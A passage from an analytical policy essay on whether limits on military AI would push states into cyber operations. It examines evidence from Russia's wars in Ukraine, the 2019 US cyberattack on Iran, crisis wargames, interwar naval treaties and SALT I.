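Two Russian operations in 2017 show the trade-off well because they used largely the same code. Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, took about six months to develop NotPetya, which encrypted the data on infected computers and spread automatically through Ukrainian businesses and then to other countries. The group spent twelve months on NotPetya's successor, BadRabbit, making the encryption reversible and removing the automatic spreading. BadRabbit hit only about 200 targets, mostly in Russia, and did little harm. Maschmeyer studied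 five disruptive Russian operations in Ukraine and found that none measurably advanced Russia's goals.

The trade-off matters here because much of the appeal of autonomous weapons is their speed. A government that gave up a drone swarm able to attack within minutes could not replace it with a cyber operation that takes a year to prepare. In a later reply to a critic, Maschmeyer (2022) wrote that cyber operations become less attractive as the goal becomes more important and urgent. In the earlier worked example, a state capped at 40 units of the weapon took up hacking only if hacking was more than 0.63 times as effective as the weapon. Maschmeyer's evidence suggests that hacking falls well below that threshold for most military purposes.

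The critic, Jason Healey (2022), objected that the theory leaves out several key factors. According to a more specific challenge in War on the Rocks, US Cyber Command is slow because of the organisation and culture of patience it inherited from the National Security Agency, not because of the technology. If so, reform or AI could make hacking a better substitute than it has been.

Maschmeyer also made an exception that covers the countries this question is mostly about. Cyber operations are most likely to be worthwhile in two situations, one of which is high-stakes competition between nuclear-armed equals that expect to fight eventually. Maschmeyer's example was the United States and China. Open force is so dangerous for them that even an unreliable alternative may be worth using, although Maschmeyer expected it to shift the balance of power only slightly.

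### Hacking and fighting in Ukraine and Syria

If states used hacking and force as parts of one effort, the two should affect each other during a war. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) tested this with 1,841 cyber attacks and 26,289 violent events from the war in eastern Ukraine between 2013 and 2016. Most of the cyber attacks were minor, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stopped working.

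They sorted the events into four daily counts, one of violence and one of hacking for each side. Then they fitted a vector autoregression, a model in which each count depends on the recent values of all four. It can show, for example, whether a burst of rebel hacking on Monday helps predict government shelling on Wednesday. They also controlled for elections, holidays and ceasefires, which might otherwise make unrelated events rise and fall together.

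Hacking did not predict violence, although violence by one side did predict violence by the other. After 30 days, rebel attacks accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in government attacks, and government attacks for about 12 per cent of the variation in rebel ones. Hacking accounted for at most 2 per cent of the variation in either side's violence. Even the two groups of hackers showed little sign of responding to each other.

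Kostyuk and Zhukov repeated the analysis for Syria's civil war, using data on 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence between 2011 and 2016, and again found little connection between the two. They compared hacking to air power in the First World War, when armies used aircraft for reconnaissance but had not learned to coordinate them with troops on the ground. By this comparison, cyber attacks and physical force could still become complements later.

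These results are weaker evidence about governments than they first appear. A single volunteer group, the Ukrainian Cyber Forces, carried out 1,392 of the 1,841 attacks, about three-quarters. Its leader said that Ukraine's security service had never taken up offers to cooperate, so it is not very surprising that its volunteers, who worked from home, did not time their attacks to match the fighting. Russian state-sponsored groups carried out only 237 attacks. The connection between violence and hacking was also stronger over longer periods. In weekly data, government violence accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in pro-rebel hacking.

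Kostyuk and Zhukov left pure propaganda out of their main analysis, but they also interviewed 14 hackers and security experts, some of whom thought Russia had moved from disruption towards propaganda for domestic reasons. Vyacheslav Volodin, who took over much of the Kremlin's domestic politics in 2011, toughened laws against the opposition and promoted information campaigns through mass media and online platforms. This is a good example of influence operations growing for their own reasons, since the Kremlin wanted these tools to use against Russians.

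### Russia's full-scale invasion

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 without the huge cyber attack that some analysts had expected instead of an invasion and others had expected alongside one. Kostyuk and Gartzke listed the cyber attacks that did occur. In January hackers defaced 70 Ukrainian websites, most of which were soon working again. An attack on the country's largest commercial bank lasted a few hours. On the day of the invasion an attack disabled much of Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian military relied on, and knocked thousands of German wind turbines offline. In March another attack cut the telecoms company Ukrtelecom to 13 per cent of its normal connectivity, but service returned quickly.

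Kostyuk and Gartzke thought Russia had more to gain from keeping Ukraine's internet running, because its intelligence services could listen in, its troops used Ukrainian networks and Google Maps, and its propagandists needed an audience. By the end of March, Ukraine's security service had shut down five bot farms that ran 100,000 fake accounts. In an assessment for the Carnegie Endowment, Bateman found that disruptive cyber attacks may have helped the initial invasion a little and did negligible damage afterwards.

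Ukraine's communications security service registered 1,350 cyber incidents in 2021, 2,543 in 2023 and almost 6,000 in 2025, according to T4P's *Cyberspace as Another Front of War*. Some of the increase probably reflects better detection. Still, hacking seems to have grown a great deal while Russia was firing as many missiles and drones as it could, so a limit on weapons can't explain the growth.

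The second half of 2025 broke the pattern. UNN's *No critical cyber incidents recorded in Ukraine by the end of 2025* reported that Ukraine's computer emergency team recorded no critical incidents, and that high-level incidents fell by 17 per cent, medium-level ones by 2 per cent and low-level ones by 87 per cent. The last drop is so steep that a change in what the team counts may explain part of it. The hackers were also giving up quick thefts in favour of long-term access, according to UNN's *Hackers are changing tactics and moving to long-term system access*, as Rovner's theory would predict.

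Recent research mostly supports the view that hacking achieved little of what physical force did. In *The war that redefined cyber war*, Torres-Soriano (2026) compared Russian cyber attacks with physical strikes on the same kinds of target. The worst cyber attacks had temporary, local effects, while the strikes did permanent damage. Torres-Soriano attributed the difference to the limits of hacking itself, strong Ukrainian defences, deterrence and poor Russian organisation. Of these, only the limits of hacking would necessarily apply to another pair of rivals.

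The claim that cyber operations are completely independent of conventional fighting now looks too strong. Kostyuk, Lindsay and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Interdependence*, matched local internet outages in 2022 and 2023 to the fighting nearby. Outages were more likely during fast-moving offensives, when cutting communications helps an attacker surprise the defenders, and less likely where the front was static and both sides had more use for a working network. Euromaidan Press has reported that cyber operations against Ukraine's power system come 48 hours before missile strikes. If that is accurate, Russia has learned to coordinate the two.

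Influence operations aimed outside Ukraine may depend even less on the fighting. In a 2025 LSE blog post, Lauren Sukin described information as an increasingly important area of competition between Russia and Ukraine's Western allies. Russia can't shell those allies without risking a much larger war, so it has a reason unrelated to AI weapons to use propaganda against them.

### What wartime evidence can't show

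A government at war can use missiles, so it has little reason to look for a substitute. Russia's behaviour since 2022 is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in peacetime after agreeing not to use some weapon. Kostyuk and Zhukov warned that major powers of similar strength might behave differently, and that no war had yet provided the data to test this.

The studies also measure only whether hacking and violence affect each other over days or weeks, while displacement would happen over years, as ministries move money and engineers. A hacking unit could double in size because its ministry had cancelled a drone programme, even if the unit's operations had nothing to do with the fighting. Daily event data would then show no connection between hacking and violence, but the displacement ratio could still be one half.

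Peacetime cases give the redirection view more support. Carnegie Endowment's *Integrating Cyber Into Warfighting* (2023) judged that Russia's hacking of Ukraine before 2022 was probably meant to stop the country from drifting towards the West by means short of war. Kostyuk and Gartzke thought Russia had apparently tried for eight years to use hacking in place of its army, and invaded when that failed. The clearest case is Stuxnet, a computer worm, allegedly built by the United States and Israel, that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Kostyuk and Gartzke described it as a substitute for Israeli air strikes.

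In both cases a government held back from force and hacked instead, so substitution can happen. However, the danger and cost of war held these governments back, and those rule out nearly every kind of attack. A limit on autonomous weapons would rule out only one kind. Israel, for instance, would still have its pilots and bombs. A government that lost only its autonomous drones would probably replace most of them with human-operated drones and a much smaller share with hacking.

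The wartime studies are therefore good evidence that hacking can't do most of what weapons do, but they reveal little about budgets. Hacking's limits make a large displacement ratio unlikely, since a ministry has little reason to buy a bad substitute unless it must spend the money anyway, though the ratio could still be above zero.

### Limits that calm everything at once

The ratio could also be negative. Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that states were much more likely to use internet conflict to supplement force than to replace it. If a limit removed 60 units of spending on autonomous weapons, and spending on hacking fell by 12 because there were fewer attacks to support, the ratio would be −0.2. Cancelling a weapons programme also leaves a rival's hackers with less to steal and nothing to sabotage.

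Propaganda can work the same way. The White House reported that Russian-language content about Ukraine rose by 2,000 per cent in November 2021, as Russia was preparing to invade. Much of it made the case for intervention, and Russia would have had less use for it if it had not been planning to invade. In its report on the first half of 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, said Russia was increasing its drone, missile and cyber attacks together.

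Activities that increase together don't necessarily cause each other, though. Russia may have increased all three because it wanted to win the war. Similarly, improving relations may lead two governments both to sign a limit and to hack each other less, in which case the limit did not cause the drop in hacking. Kostyuk and Gartzke warned about the reverse mistake, in which a common cause makes two independent activities look like substitutes.

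The closest thing to a test in these wars is the Minsk ceasefire of September 2014, which restricted violence in eastern Ukraine but not hacking. Kostyuk and Zhukov's data show no surge of hacking to make up for the lull in fighting. Pro-Ukrainian hackers settled into two to four operations a day, with occasional spikes, and pro-Russian hacking had been declining since the summer. Armageddon, an espionage campaign against Ukrainian government websites, intensified before the ceasefire and then dropped rapidly. Perhaps the ceasefire calmed the hackers too, or perhaps they had wanted to learn Ukraine's negotiating position and no longer needed it once Ukraine had signed.

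## The view that cyber rivalry lowers the risk of war

Some people accept that limits on weapons could push governments into hacking, and would welcome it. A government that wants to hit back at a rival can disrupt the rival's computers without killing anyone, and the rival can ignore the attack or reply in kind. If two governments are going to harm each other anyway, hacking seems much better than missiles.

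On this view, a high displacement ratio would not be bad in itself, because it doesn't measure the risk of war. Suppose, with invented figures, that an air strike has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war and a cyber operation has a 0.5 per cent chance. A government could replace one air strike with ten cyber operations and still run slightly less risk, but with eleven it would run more. The argument therefore depends on how much safer cyber operations are, and on how many more of them governments carry out because they think they are safe.

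Healey and Jervis, who usually side with the pessimists about cyber conflict, found that as of 2020 no state had answered another state's cyber attack with conventional weapons. Iran had attacked American banks and North Korea's WannaCry had disrupted British hospitals, but the publicly known responses were mild. An Israeli air strike on a building that Hamas hackers used came closest to an exception, but Hamas isn't a state, and Israel gave a warning, so the building was empty.

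States have also used cyber attacks to respond to force. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia responded with economic threats and attacks that overload computer networks, according to the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* Healey and Jervis cite a survey in which Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyber attack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. This may help explain why such exchanges stay small.

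### The American cyberattack on Iran in June 2019

In June 2019 the United States blamed Iran for attacks on two oil tankers near the Persian Gulf. On 20 June Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone. The United States said the drone was in international airspace and Iran said it was in Iranian airspace, according to the German broadcaster DW. President Trump planned air strikes in response, then called them off at the last minute. Trump said the strikes would have killed 150 people, which would not have been "proportionate".

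That night US Cyber Command attacked Iranian military computers. Nakashima (2019), in *With Trump's Approval, Pentagon Launched Cyber Strikes Against Iran*, reported that the attack disabled systems controlling rocket and missile launches. Two months later, Nakashima and Sonne (2019), in *U.S. Military Carried Out Secret Cyber Strike on Iran*, reported that Cyber Command had knocked out a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guard used to target oil tankers. Trump also promised new sanctions. Healey and Jervis note that Trump correctly expected Iran not to respond violently.

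This is close to an ideal example for the view that cyber rivalry lowers the risk of war. A president wanted to respond, thought the military option would kill too many people, and had a cyber option that killed nobody.

Nakashima's sources said that the operation had been in preparation for weeks, if not months, and that the Pentagon had proposed it after the tanker attacks, apparently before Iran shot down the drone. Israel Hayom's *US launched cyberattack on Iran after drone downing* (2019) also described it as a contingency plan. So the cyberattack was not devised as a replacement for the air strikes. Disabling a country's missile launchers also makes sense just before bombing it, so the cyberattack and the strikes may have been complementary parts of one plan, and Trump cancelled only the strikes. If the cyberattack would have gone ahead in either case, cancelling the strikes did not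 push any activity into cyber operations, and the displacement ratio is zero.

Having the cyberattack ready could still have made it easier for Trump to cancel the strikes without appearing weak. That would be a benefit of hacking, but governments with good hackers already have it, even without a limit on weapons pushing more money into cyber operations.

No rule prevented Trump from bombing Iran, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of limits. The calm was also brief. In January 2020 an American strike killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. The cyberattack may have postponed a clash, or it may have had nothing to do with the lull, since cancelling the air strikes would have avoided that night's escalation anyway.

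### Surveys and wargames of invented crises

The political scientists Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano used invented crises to study the effect of hacking, because in a single real crisis it can't be separated from the effects of everything else that happened. For their Atlantic Council paper, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel in December 2018 and January 2019. Each person advised Green, a fictional nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival, Purple.

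Jensen and Valeriano randomly varied whether the crisis involved a cyber incident and whether Green's response options included cyber operations. Participants chose a general stance and then specific actions that fit it. These are the totals for the three countries.

| Recommended stance | People with cyber options | People without cyber options |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalate | 688 | 680 |
| Respond in proportion | 651 | 663 |
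| Escalate | 156 | 155 |

About one person in ten wanted to escalate, whether or not cyber options were available. The share ranged from 5.5 per cent among Israelis to 15.8 per cent among Russians.

Cyber options made more difference to the actions people chose. Americans who wanted a proportional response picked a military show of force 110 times when they had no cyber options and 66 times when they had them. That looks like substitution of cyber operations for force, although some of the drop may have come simply because the list of options was longer.

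*How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019), published days after the attack on Iran, reported that 69 per cent of those who chose to escalate preferred cyber options. These options were not all mild, and among Russians who wanted to escalate, the most popular was an attack on the rival's nuclear command and control, which 24 people chose.

By then Jensen and Valeriano had also run 277 wargame experiments with security professionals, business people and students. These players were reluctant to escalate by hacking and preferred to use hacking for proportionate replies. *How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) later reported on wargames between equally powerful rivals that again randomly varied the trigger and the available responses. Players who could hack did so instead of taking more escalatory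 actions, while those who couldn't escalated by conventional means more often, whatever had triggered the crisis. This is the best experimental evidence for the view, because it compares what people did with and without the ability to hack.

### Whether the other side calms down

An operation defuses a crisis only if the rival recognises it as restraint. In a 2021 paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?*, Fischerkeller objected that Jensen and Valeriano's early experiments had not tested whether the rival would do so. Purple, the rival state in the experiments, never responded to the players' moves. Valeriano and Jensen had also written that it remained an open question how an opponent would perceive such moves.

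Fischerkeller found other problems in the design. Participants chose their stance before they saw which actions were available, so the cyber options could not have influenced it. That explains why the two columns of the table are so alike. The researchers had also decided in advance which actions counted as de-escalatory. If a participant wanted to calm the crisis and picked a cyber operation from the de-escalatory list, that showed the participant was willing to hack for that purpose, but not that hacking would work.

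The survey offers a hint about how victims react to cyber attacks. When the crisis involved a cyber incident, 157 of 1,495 people wanted Green to escalate, compared with 154 of 1,498 when it didn't. So people seem to have found a cyber attack no more provoking than other possible causes of the crisis. This is somewhat reassuring, but cyber operations may still not calm anyone.

Fischerkeller's criticism predates the 2024 results from Jensen and colleagues, which partly address it because they cover actions as well as stances. But the main finding is about restraint by the side doing the hacking.

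Games with experienced officials give less support to the idea that hacking replaces force. Fischerkeller cites six crisis games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, which involved 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional attacks, and many feared that hacking could lead to nuclear war. In the sixth, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, one team's leader opened with a series of cyberattacks and followed them with a large conventional offensive.

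Supporters of the view often say that hacking has the advantage that the attacker can undo the damage. Fischerkeller thinks this is a drawback in a crisis. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. A government that attacks in a way it can reverse can still back down, so the opponent may take the attack as a sign of weak commitment and press harder. That reasoning is untested too, and Iran did not press harder in the days after the American cyberattack.

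### Four mechanisms

Healey and Jervis think hacking can calm or inflame a rivalry, depending on how close the two governments already are to war. They describe four mechanisms.

In calm periods the main mechanism is Pressure Release. When a government is provoked and feels it has to respond, hacking lets it do so without killing anyone. The rival then absorbs the damage quietly or hacks back, and the confrontation fades. This is negative feedback, in which a change produces a force that opposes it.

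In Spark, each government answers intrusions with bolder ones until someone does so much damage, or acts so recklessly, that the victim responds with force. Healey and Jervis trace part of such a chain. Putin believed that Washington was behind the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records, and this belief contributed to Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. American hackers later attacked Russia's main troll farm, an organisation that posts propaganda under false identities.

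The spread of the internet could explain some of the growth in hacking, but Healey and Jervis doubt that it explains why hackers have become bolder. In 2008 Chinese hackers broke into both American presidential campaigns and used what they found only for intelligence. Russia used the same technique in 2016, but more boldly, releasing stolen emails to influence the election result.

In the "Pull Out the Big Guns" scenario, the crisis starts outside cyberspace, for example over disputed territory. Because more is at stake, governments use the damaging cyber tools they had been holding back, and the victims are more willing to respond with military force.

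The Escalation Inversion is the most worrying mechanism because hacking speeds up the rush to war. A cyber weapon often depends on a flaw that the victim can repair after discovering it. A government that expects war therefore has reason to strike while its access still works, and to fear that its rival is thinking the same way. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to open a conflict with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous". Healey and Jervis compare the effect to the mobilisation timetables that hurried governments into the First World War.

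Public tolerance of hacking helps to keep a confrontation small in peacetime. But in an acute crisis, a government that expects its rival to tolerate a cyberattack has one more reason to try one.

The attack on Iran's missile computers could have raised or lowered the risk of war. Trump had publicly called off the air strikes, so Iran could treat the loss of some launch systems as the end of the matter. If Iranian commanders had believed bombers were on their way, the same failure would have looked like the start of a war and given them a reason to fire whatever missiles still worked.

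Only Pressure Release has much historical evidence to support it. Fischerkeller pointed out in 2021 that nobody had any experience of cyber operations in a militarised crisis between two nuclear-armed equals, so the case for the Escalation Inversion rests mainly on theory and on what officials say they would do. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, concluded that cyber conflict had constantly intensified but had not yet escalated beyond cyberspace. They suspected that this was partly because major powers had seldom fought each other since the Cold War. If they are right, the lack of escalation partly reflects a peaceful period and may not continue after that period ends.

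### Hacking nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to study the targets where a mistake would matter most. Most of the 580 players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. They formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing a rival of equal strength.

In the first crisis, the rival seized a border region after stirring up an uprising there. In the second, the rival invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Schneider and colleagues varied whether the team could hack the rival's nuclear command system, and whether the rival could hack the team's. Either attack was highly likely to stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

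| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Hacked nuclear command, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could hack, not vulnerable | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Could hack, also vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerable, could not hack | 28% | Not offered | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not offered | 0% |

Many strategists had expected vulnerable states to fire first, for fear of losing their weapons. In the game, vulnerability mostly made teams more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Only teams that could hack their rival used nuclear weapons, and only in the second crisis. Players also had great faith in hacking. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without this ability still included it in their plans for the second crisis.

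Many players said they hacked because it was the less escalatory option, as supporters of cyber rivalry would hope. But in the second crisis, 43 teams planned to disable or destroy the rival's nuclear forces. Twenty of them planned to do it by hacking alone and four without hacking. The other 19, nearly half, planned to use hacking to complement force, combining it with other attacks such as air strikes.

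Some vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or automated the launch, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. Schneider and colleagues warn that this makes an accidental nuclear war more likely. Automating the launch also conflicts with the human control that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima and that the UN General Assembly demanded in Resolution 80/23. If limits on military AI pushed more hackers towards nuclear command systems, governments could have a reason to abandon those limits.

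The game probably overstates the danger. Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave players a far more effective cyber weapon than a real state is likely to have. Even so, only 9 per cent of teams, about ten at most, used nuclear weapons in the second crisis. The rival never responded to anything the players did, so Fischerkeller's complaint about the earlier experiments applies here too. The results are evidence of what an attacker might be tempted to do, but how the victim would react is still unknown.

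### Less time to decide

Pressure Release takes time, because the victim has to notice the attack, work out who did it and judge that the attacker meant it to be limited. If AI pushes military decisions towards machine speed, as Deen and others fear, leaders will have less time to do this.

Healey and Singh don't discuss shorter decision times directly, but two of their concepts help to work out the consequences. Feedback lag is the time between an action and a noticeable response, and feedback gain is the size of the response relative to the action. If each reply in an exchange is 0.8 times as severe as the attack before it, severity falls to about a tenth of its original level after ten replies. If each is 1.2 times as severe, it grows about sixfold. Faster replies don't change either result, but they shorten the time people have to intervene, from more than two months if the ten replies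 come a week apart to ten minutes if they come a minute apart.

AI that spots attacks quickly would also help prevent escalation. Healey and Singh think that long lags make escalation more likely, because governments can't tell what effect their actions are having, and a victim may not connect an attack with something it did long before. But AI could be dangerous if it speeds up decisions more than investigations. If investigators need two days to trace an attack and leaders have three days to respond, the leaders can find out who attacked before they respond. If AI cuts the investigation to six hours and the time to respond to one hour, they will have to respond before they know.

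AI may also find and repair software flaws automatically, which Healey and Singh list as one of its possible calming effects. But by the logic of the Escalation Inversion, faster repairs could be dangerous in an acute crisis, because hackers who might soon lose their access have more reason to use it immediately.

As AI makes hacking easier, more people will be able to hack. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports some reassuring results from Tantalus, a wargame with 1,090 players across 394 games. Players chose an action, received any threats from the others, and could then change their minds before acting. Threats were as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional one. But players threatened hackers much less often, apparently because they thought hacking was inevitable. That attitude may keep responses mild in peacetime, but it also lets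 hacking grow, which makes a Spark more likely.

Rules that keep people in charge of major decisions could slow down a crisis. A limit on AI in nuclear command might therefore push some effort into hacking, but also give leaders more time to interpret a hack. But none of the limits agreed since 2024 clearly covers software that retaliates against hackers automatically, where an exchange of attacks could move fastest.

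### When hacking is the safer outlet

The view is most convincing when neither government expects a war soon and hacking replaces an attack that would have killed people. The target matters too. Knocking out the database that Iran used to target tankers made it harder for Iran to harass shipping, but did not leave Iran defenceless. Disabling its missile launchers was riskier, and doing the same to a nuclear-armed state would be riskier still.

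A limit on military AI would mostly move money and staff into cyber operations in calm years, when the argument in Pressure Release is strongest. But the extra hackers would use some of that time to break into foreign networks, and they could still use that access in a later crisis, such as one over Taiwan. In the invented example, ten cyber operations carried slightly less risk of war than one air strike. If one of the ten took place in an acute crisis and carried a risk of 10 per cent instead of 0.5, the total risk would be about 14 per cent.

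Even a displacement ratio of one could leave the world safer if governments kept out of each other's nuclear command systems, as some experts have proposed. But a much smaller ratio could make the world more dangerous if the extra hackers targeted those systems.

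## What happened to the weapons that naval and missile treaties left free

Displacement is easiest to check with warships and missiles, because governments counted them and often published the figures. It should also be most likely there, because a shipyard that may not build battleships can build cruisers, and engineers can redesign a missile with one warhead to carry three. Hacking is a much poorer substitute for a drone swarm than a cruiser is for a battleship, so a limit on military AI would probably displace less effort than these treaties did, unless AI engineers and chips turn out to be very easy to reassign.

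### Battleships and cruisers after 1922

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that navies then considered decisive. The treaty limited the American and British fleets to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan's to 315,000, and the French and Italian fleets to 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the signatories could not start building one for ten years.

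Aircraft carriers had their own limits on total tonnage, but cruisers, destroyers and submarines had none. Cruisers were smaller and faster than battleships, and they scouted for the fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a navy could have as many cruisers as its government would pay for.

The treaty stopped a great deal of building. The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled 66 capital ships, many of them old, according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023). Leo Amery, a British minister, gave Parliament an estimate for modern ships alone. He said the United States would have five finished or under construction if governments ratified the treaty and 16 if they did not (Hansard, 1922). Japan would have two instead of ten, counting four that it had only planned.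 Britain gave up four planned capital ships because of the treaty (Hansard, 1926).

Competition in cruisers began almost at once. *The Urge to Compete* (Gray, 1974) quotes the strategist Hedley Bull's judgment that the treaty "channelled competition into the field of cruisers, destroyers, and submarines". Within two years, Bull wrote, all the signatories were laying down cruisers of the maximum size. In February 1927 the British Empire had 11 cruisers under construction, Japan six and the United States two, according to Hansard (1927).

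The table compares the capital ships each navy gave up with the cruisers carrying 8-inch guns it had built or planned by 1930. The last column shows what a second treaty, signed in London that year, allowed. The cruiser figures come from an answer in Hansard (1930).

| Navy | Modern capital ships given up | 8-inch cruisers built or planned by 1930 | 8-inch cruisers under the London treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
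| United States | 11 | 23 | 15 before 1936, up to 18 later |
| British Empire | 4 | 18 | 15 |
| Japan | 8 | More than 12 | 12 |

Cruiser fleets as a whole had shrunk, however. Britain's fell from 112 cruisers in 1914 to 51 in 1928, and the United States' from 35 to 32, according to Hansard (1928). The First World War and the end of the German fleet came between those dates, so the drop is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. But since total numbers fell, the race was in new, large cruisers. Britain had finished seven of these by 1928 and the United States none.

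### How much of the cruiser race the treaty caused

The best evidence that the treaty caused some of this building comes from William Bridgeman, the British minister responsible for the navy. In 1927 the three largest naval powers met in Geneva to try to limit cruisers too. In a cable from the conference, available in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, Bridgeman said that accepting the 10,000-ton limit at Washington had launched Britain on a programme. The maximum had become the standard size because no navy wanted its cruisers to meet larger ones.

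But navies had other reasons to build cruisers. In 1930, 34 British cruisers were at least ten years old, compared with ten Japanese and four American ones, so Britain would have needed replacements under any treaty. In 1924, Members of Parliament argued over whether new cruisers were for defence or for relieving unemployment (Hansard, 1924). That year, the chairman of the naval committee in the US House of Representatives wanted eight fast cruisers so that the American navy could equal the British one, while Britain was planning five more (Hansard, 1924). Each navy's cruisers gave the other a reason to build, whatever had started the race. *Treaty Cruiser*, a GlobalSecurity article, dates the start of the race to a large Japanese programme announced in 1922. Japan may have wanted those ships anyway, given how early it announced them.

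Any estimate of how far the treaty shifted American demand from capital ships to cruisers depends on a guess about what the navy would have built without it. At roughly 35,000 tons each, the 11 capital ships that the United States abandoned came to 385,000 tons. The 23 cruisers that the navy wanted by 1930 came to 230,000 tons. If the treaty caused all of that demand, the navy wanted about 0.6 tons of cruisers for each ton of capital ships it gave up. The ratio is lower if the navy would have built some of the cruisers anyway.

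The figure of 385,000 tons may be too high. Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, pointed out that Congress had already slowed the battleship programme and voted overwhelmingly for a disarmament conference. If Congress would have completed only five of the 11 ships without the treaty, the treaty removed 175,000 tons, and the upper bound on the ratio rises to 1.3.

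Hoffman thought the American and British navies would have been no bigger without the treaties. US naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level and stayed near there until 1934, and between 1923 and 1932 Congress authorised fewer ships than the treaties allowed. Most of the money that had gone into battleships during and just after the war therefore seems to have left the navy. The Brito–Intriligator model depends on the legislature letting the military keep what a treaty saves, but Congress did not do so.

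The race also harmed relations between Britain and the United States, even though the two governments had little reason to fight each other and only a modest amount of shipbuilding had shifted into cruisers. Bull described their cruiser rivalry of 1927 to 1929 as a source of serious friction, and Hall (1982) found that relations reached their lowest point after the Geneva conference failed. However, Britain responded to the failure by postponing two of the three cruisers it had planned to start that year, according to Hansard (1927).

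### Carriers, cheating and the London treaty

The treaty also moved effort into aircraft carriers, and this effect is easier to trace. It let each power convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States used two unfinished battlecruisers to make the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, which Hoffman says would not have existed without the treaty. When American admirals asked Congress for money, they put modernising battleships first and carriers last. Hoffman found similar priorities in Britain and Japan, and concluded that all three navies built fewer battleships and put more into carriers than they would have liked.

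Carriers proved far more useful than battleships in the Second World War. A limit can thus unintentionally push governments towards the more powerful weapon, and a displacement ratio measured in tons would not show this.

Some of the treaty's failures were cheating rather than shifting rivalry into weapons it left free. Hoffman reports that Japan understated the size of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, and that the two American carriers were also 3,000 tons too heavy. Building an additional 10,000-ton cruiser was legal, and counts as a shift in rivalry if the treaty prompted it, but building a 13,000-ton cruiser and reporting it as 10,000 tons was a violation.

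The London treaty of 1930 capped the cruisers that earlier limits had left free, along with destroyers and submarines. Its opening article, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause on building capital ships through 1936. The treaty allowed Japan 60 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. The United States put off or gave up eight of its 23 planned heavy cruisers, and Japanese building programmes fell to post-war lows in 1930 and 1931.

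The Depression was also straining government budgets, so the treaty doesn't deserve all the credit. Nor did it last. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and Maurer and Maurer attribute the collapse to politics, with Americans turning inward and Japanese militarists believing that the United States would no longer pay for a naval race. By then, a loophole for some class of ship was not the main problem.

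### Launchers and warheads in SALT I

The missile agreement of 1972, SALT I, had a larger gap. For five years, it froze the number of launchers, meaning the underground silos and submarine tubes from which missiles are fired. The United States could have 1,054 launchers on land and 656 at sea, and the Soviet Union 1,607 and 740. The agreement did not limit warheads, the bombs that the missiles carry.

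Early missiles had one warhead each, so a count of launchers was nearly a count of warheads. That changed with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, reconstructed the American decisions from government archives and found a letter of June 1972 from a White House official to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. The official wrote that the 1,710 American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, roughly three and a half each, against about 3,700 warheads for the larger Soviet missile force.

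Officials had seen the problem three years earlier. Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would later lead the negotiations, warned that when a treaty leaves weapons out "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Kieninger's text dates the remark to June 1969, but a footnote places it at a National Security Council meeting on 17 July. The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, dated 17 July 1969, resolve most of the discrepancy by showing that Smith was speaking to the Review Group, a committee of officials under Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser.

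According to the minutes, Kissinger later repeated the point as the main argument for a broad agreement. Smith also mentioned the 1963 test ban as a precedent. It had left underground nuclear tests legal, and some observers thought the United States was testing more under the ban than before it.

Smith's solution, a proposal called Stop Where We Are, would have frozen launchers and banned MIRVs and missile defences at the same time. It had to come early because satellites and radar could detect a MIRV test, but once a government had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of land-based missiles with MIRVs and scheduled 21 more for the next year.

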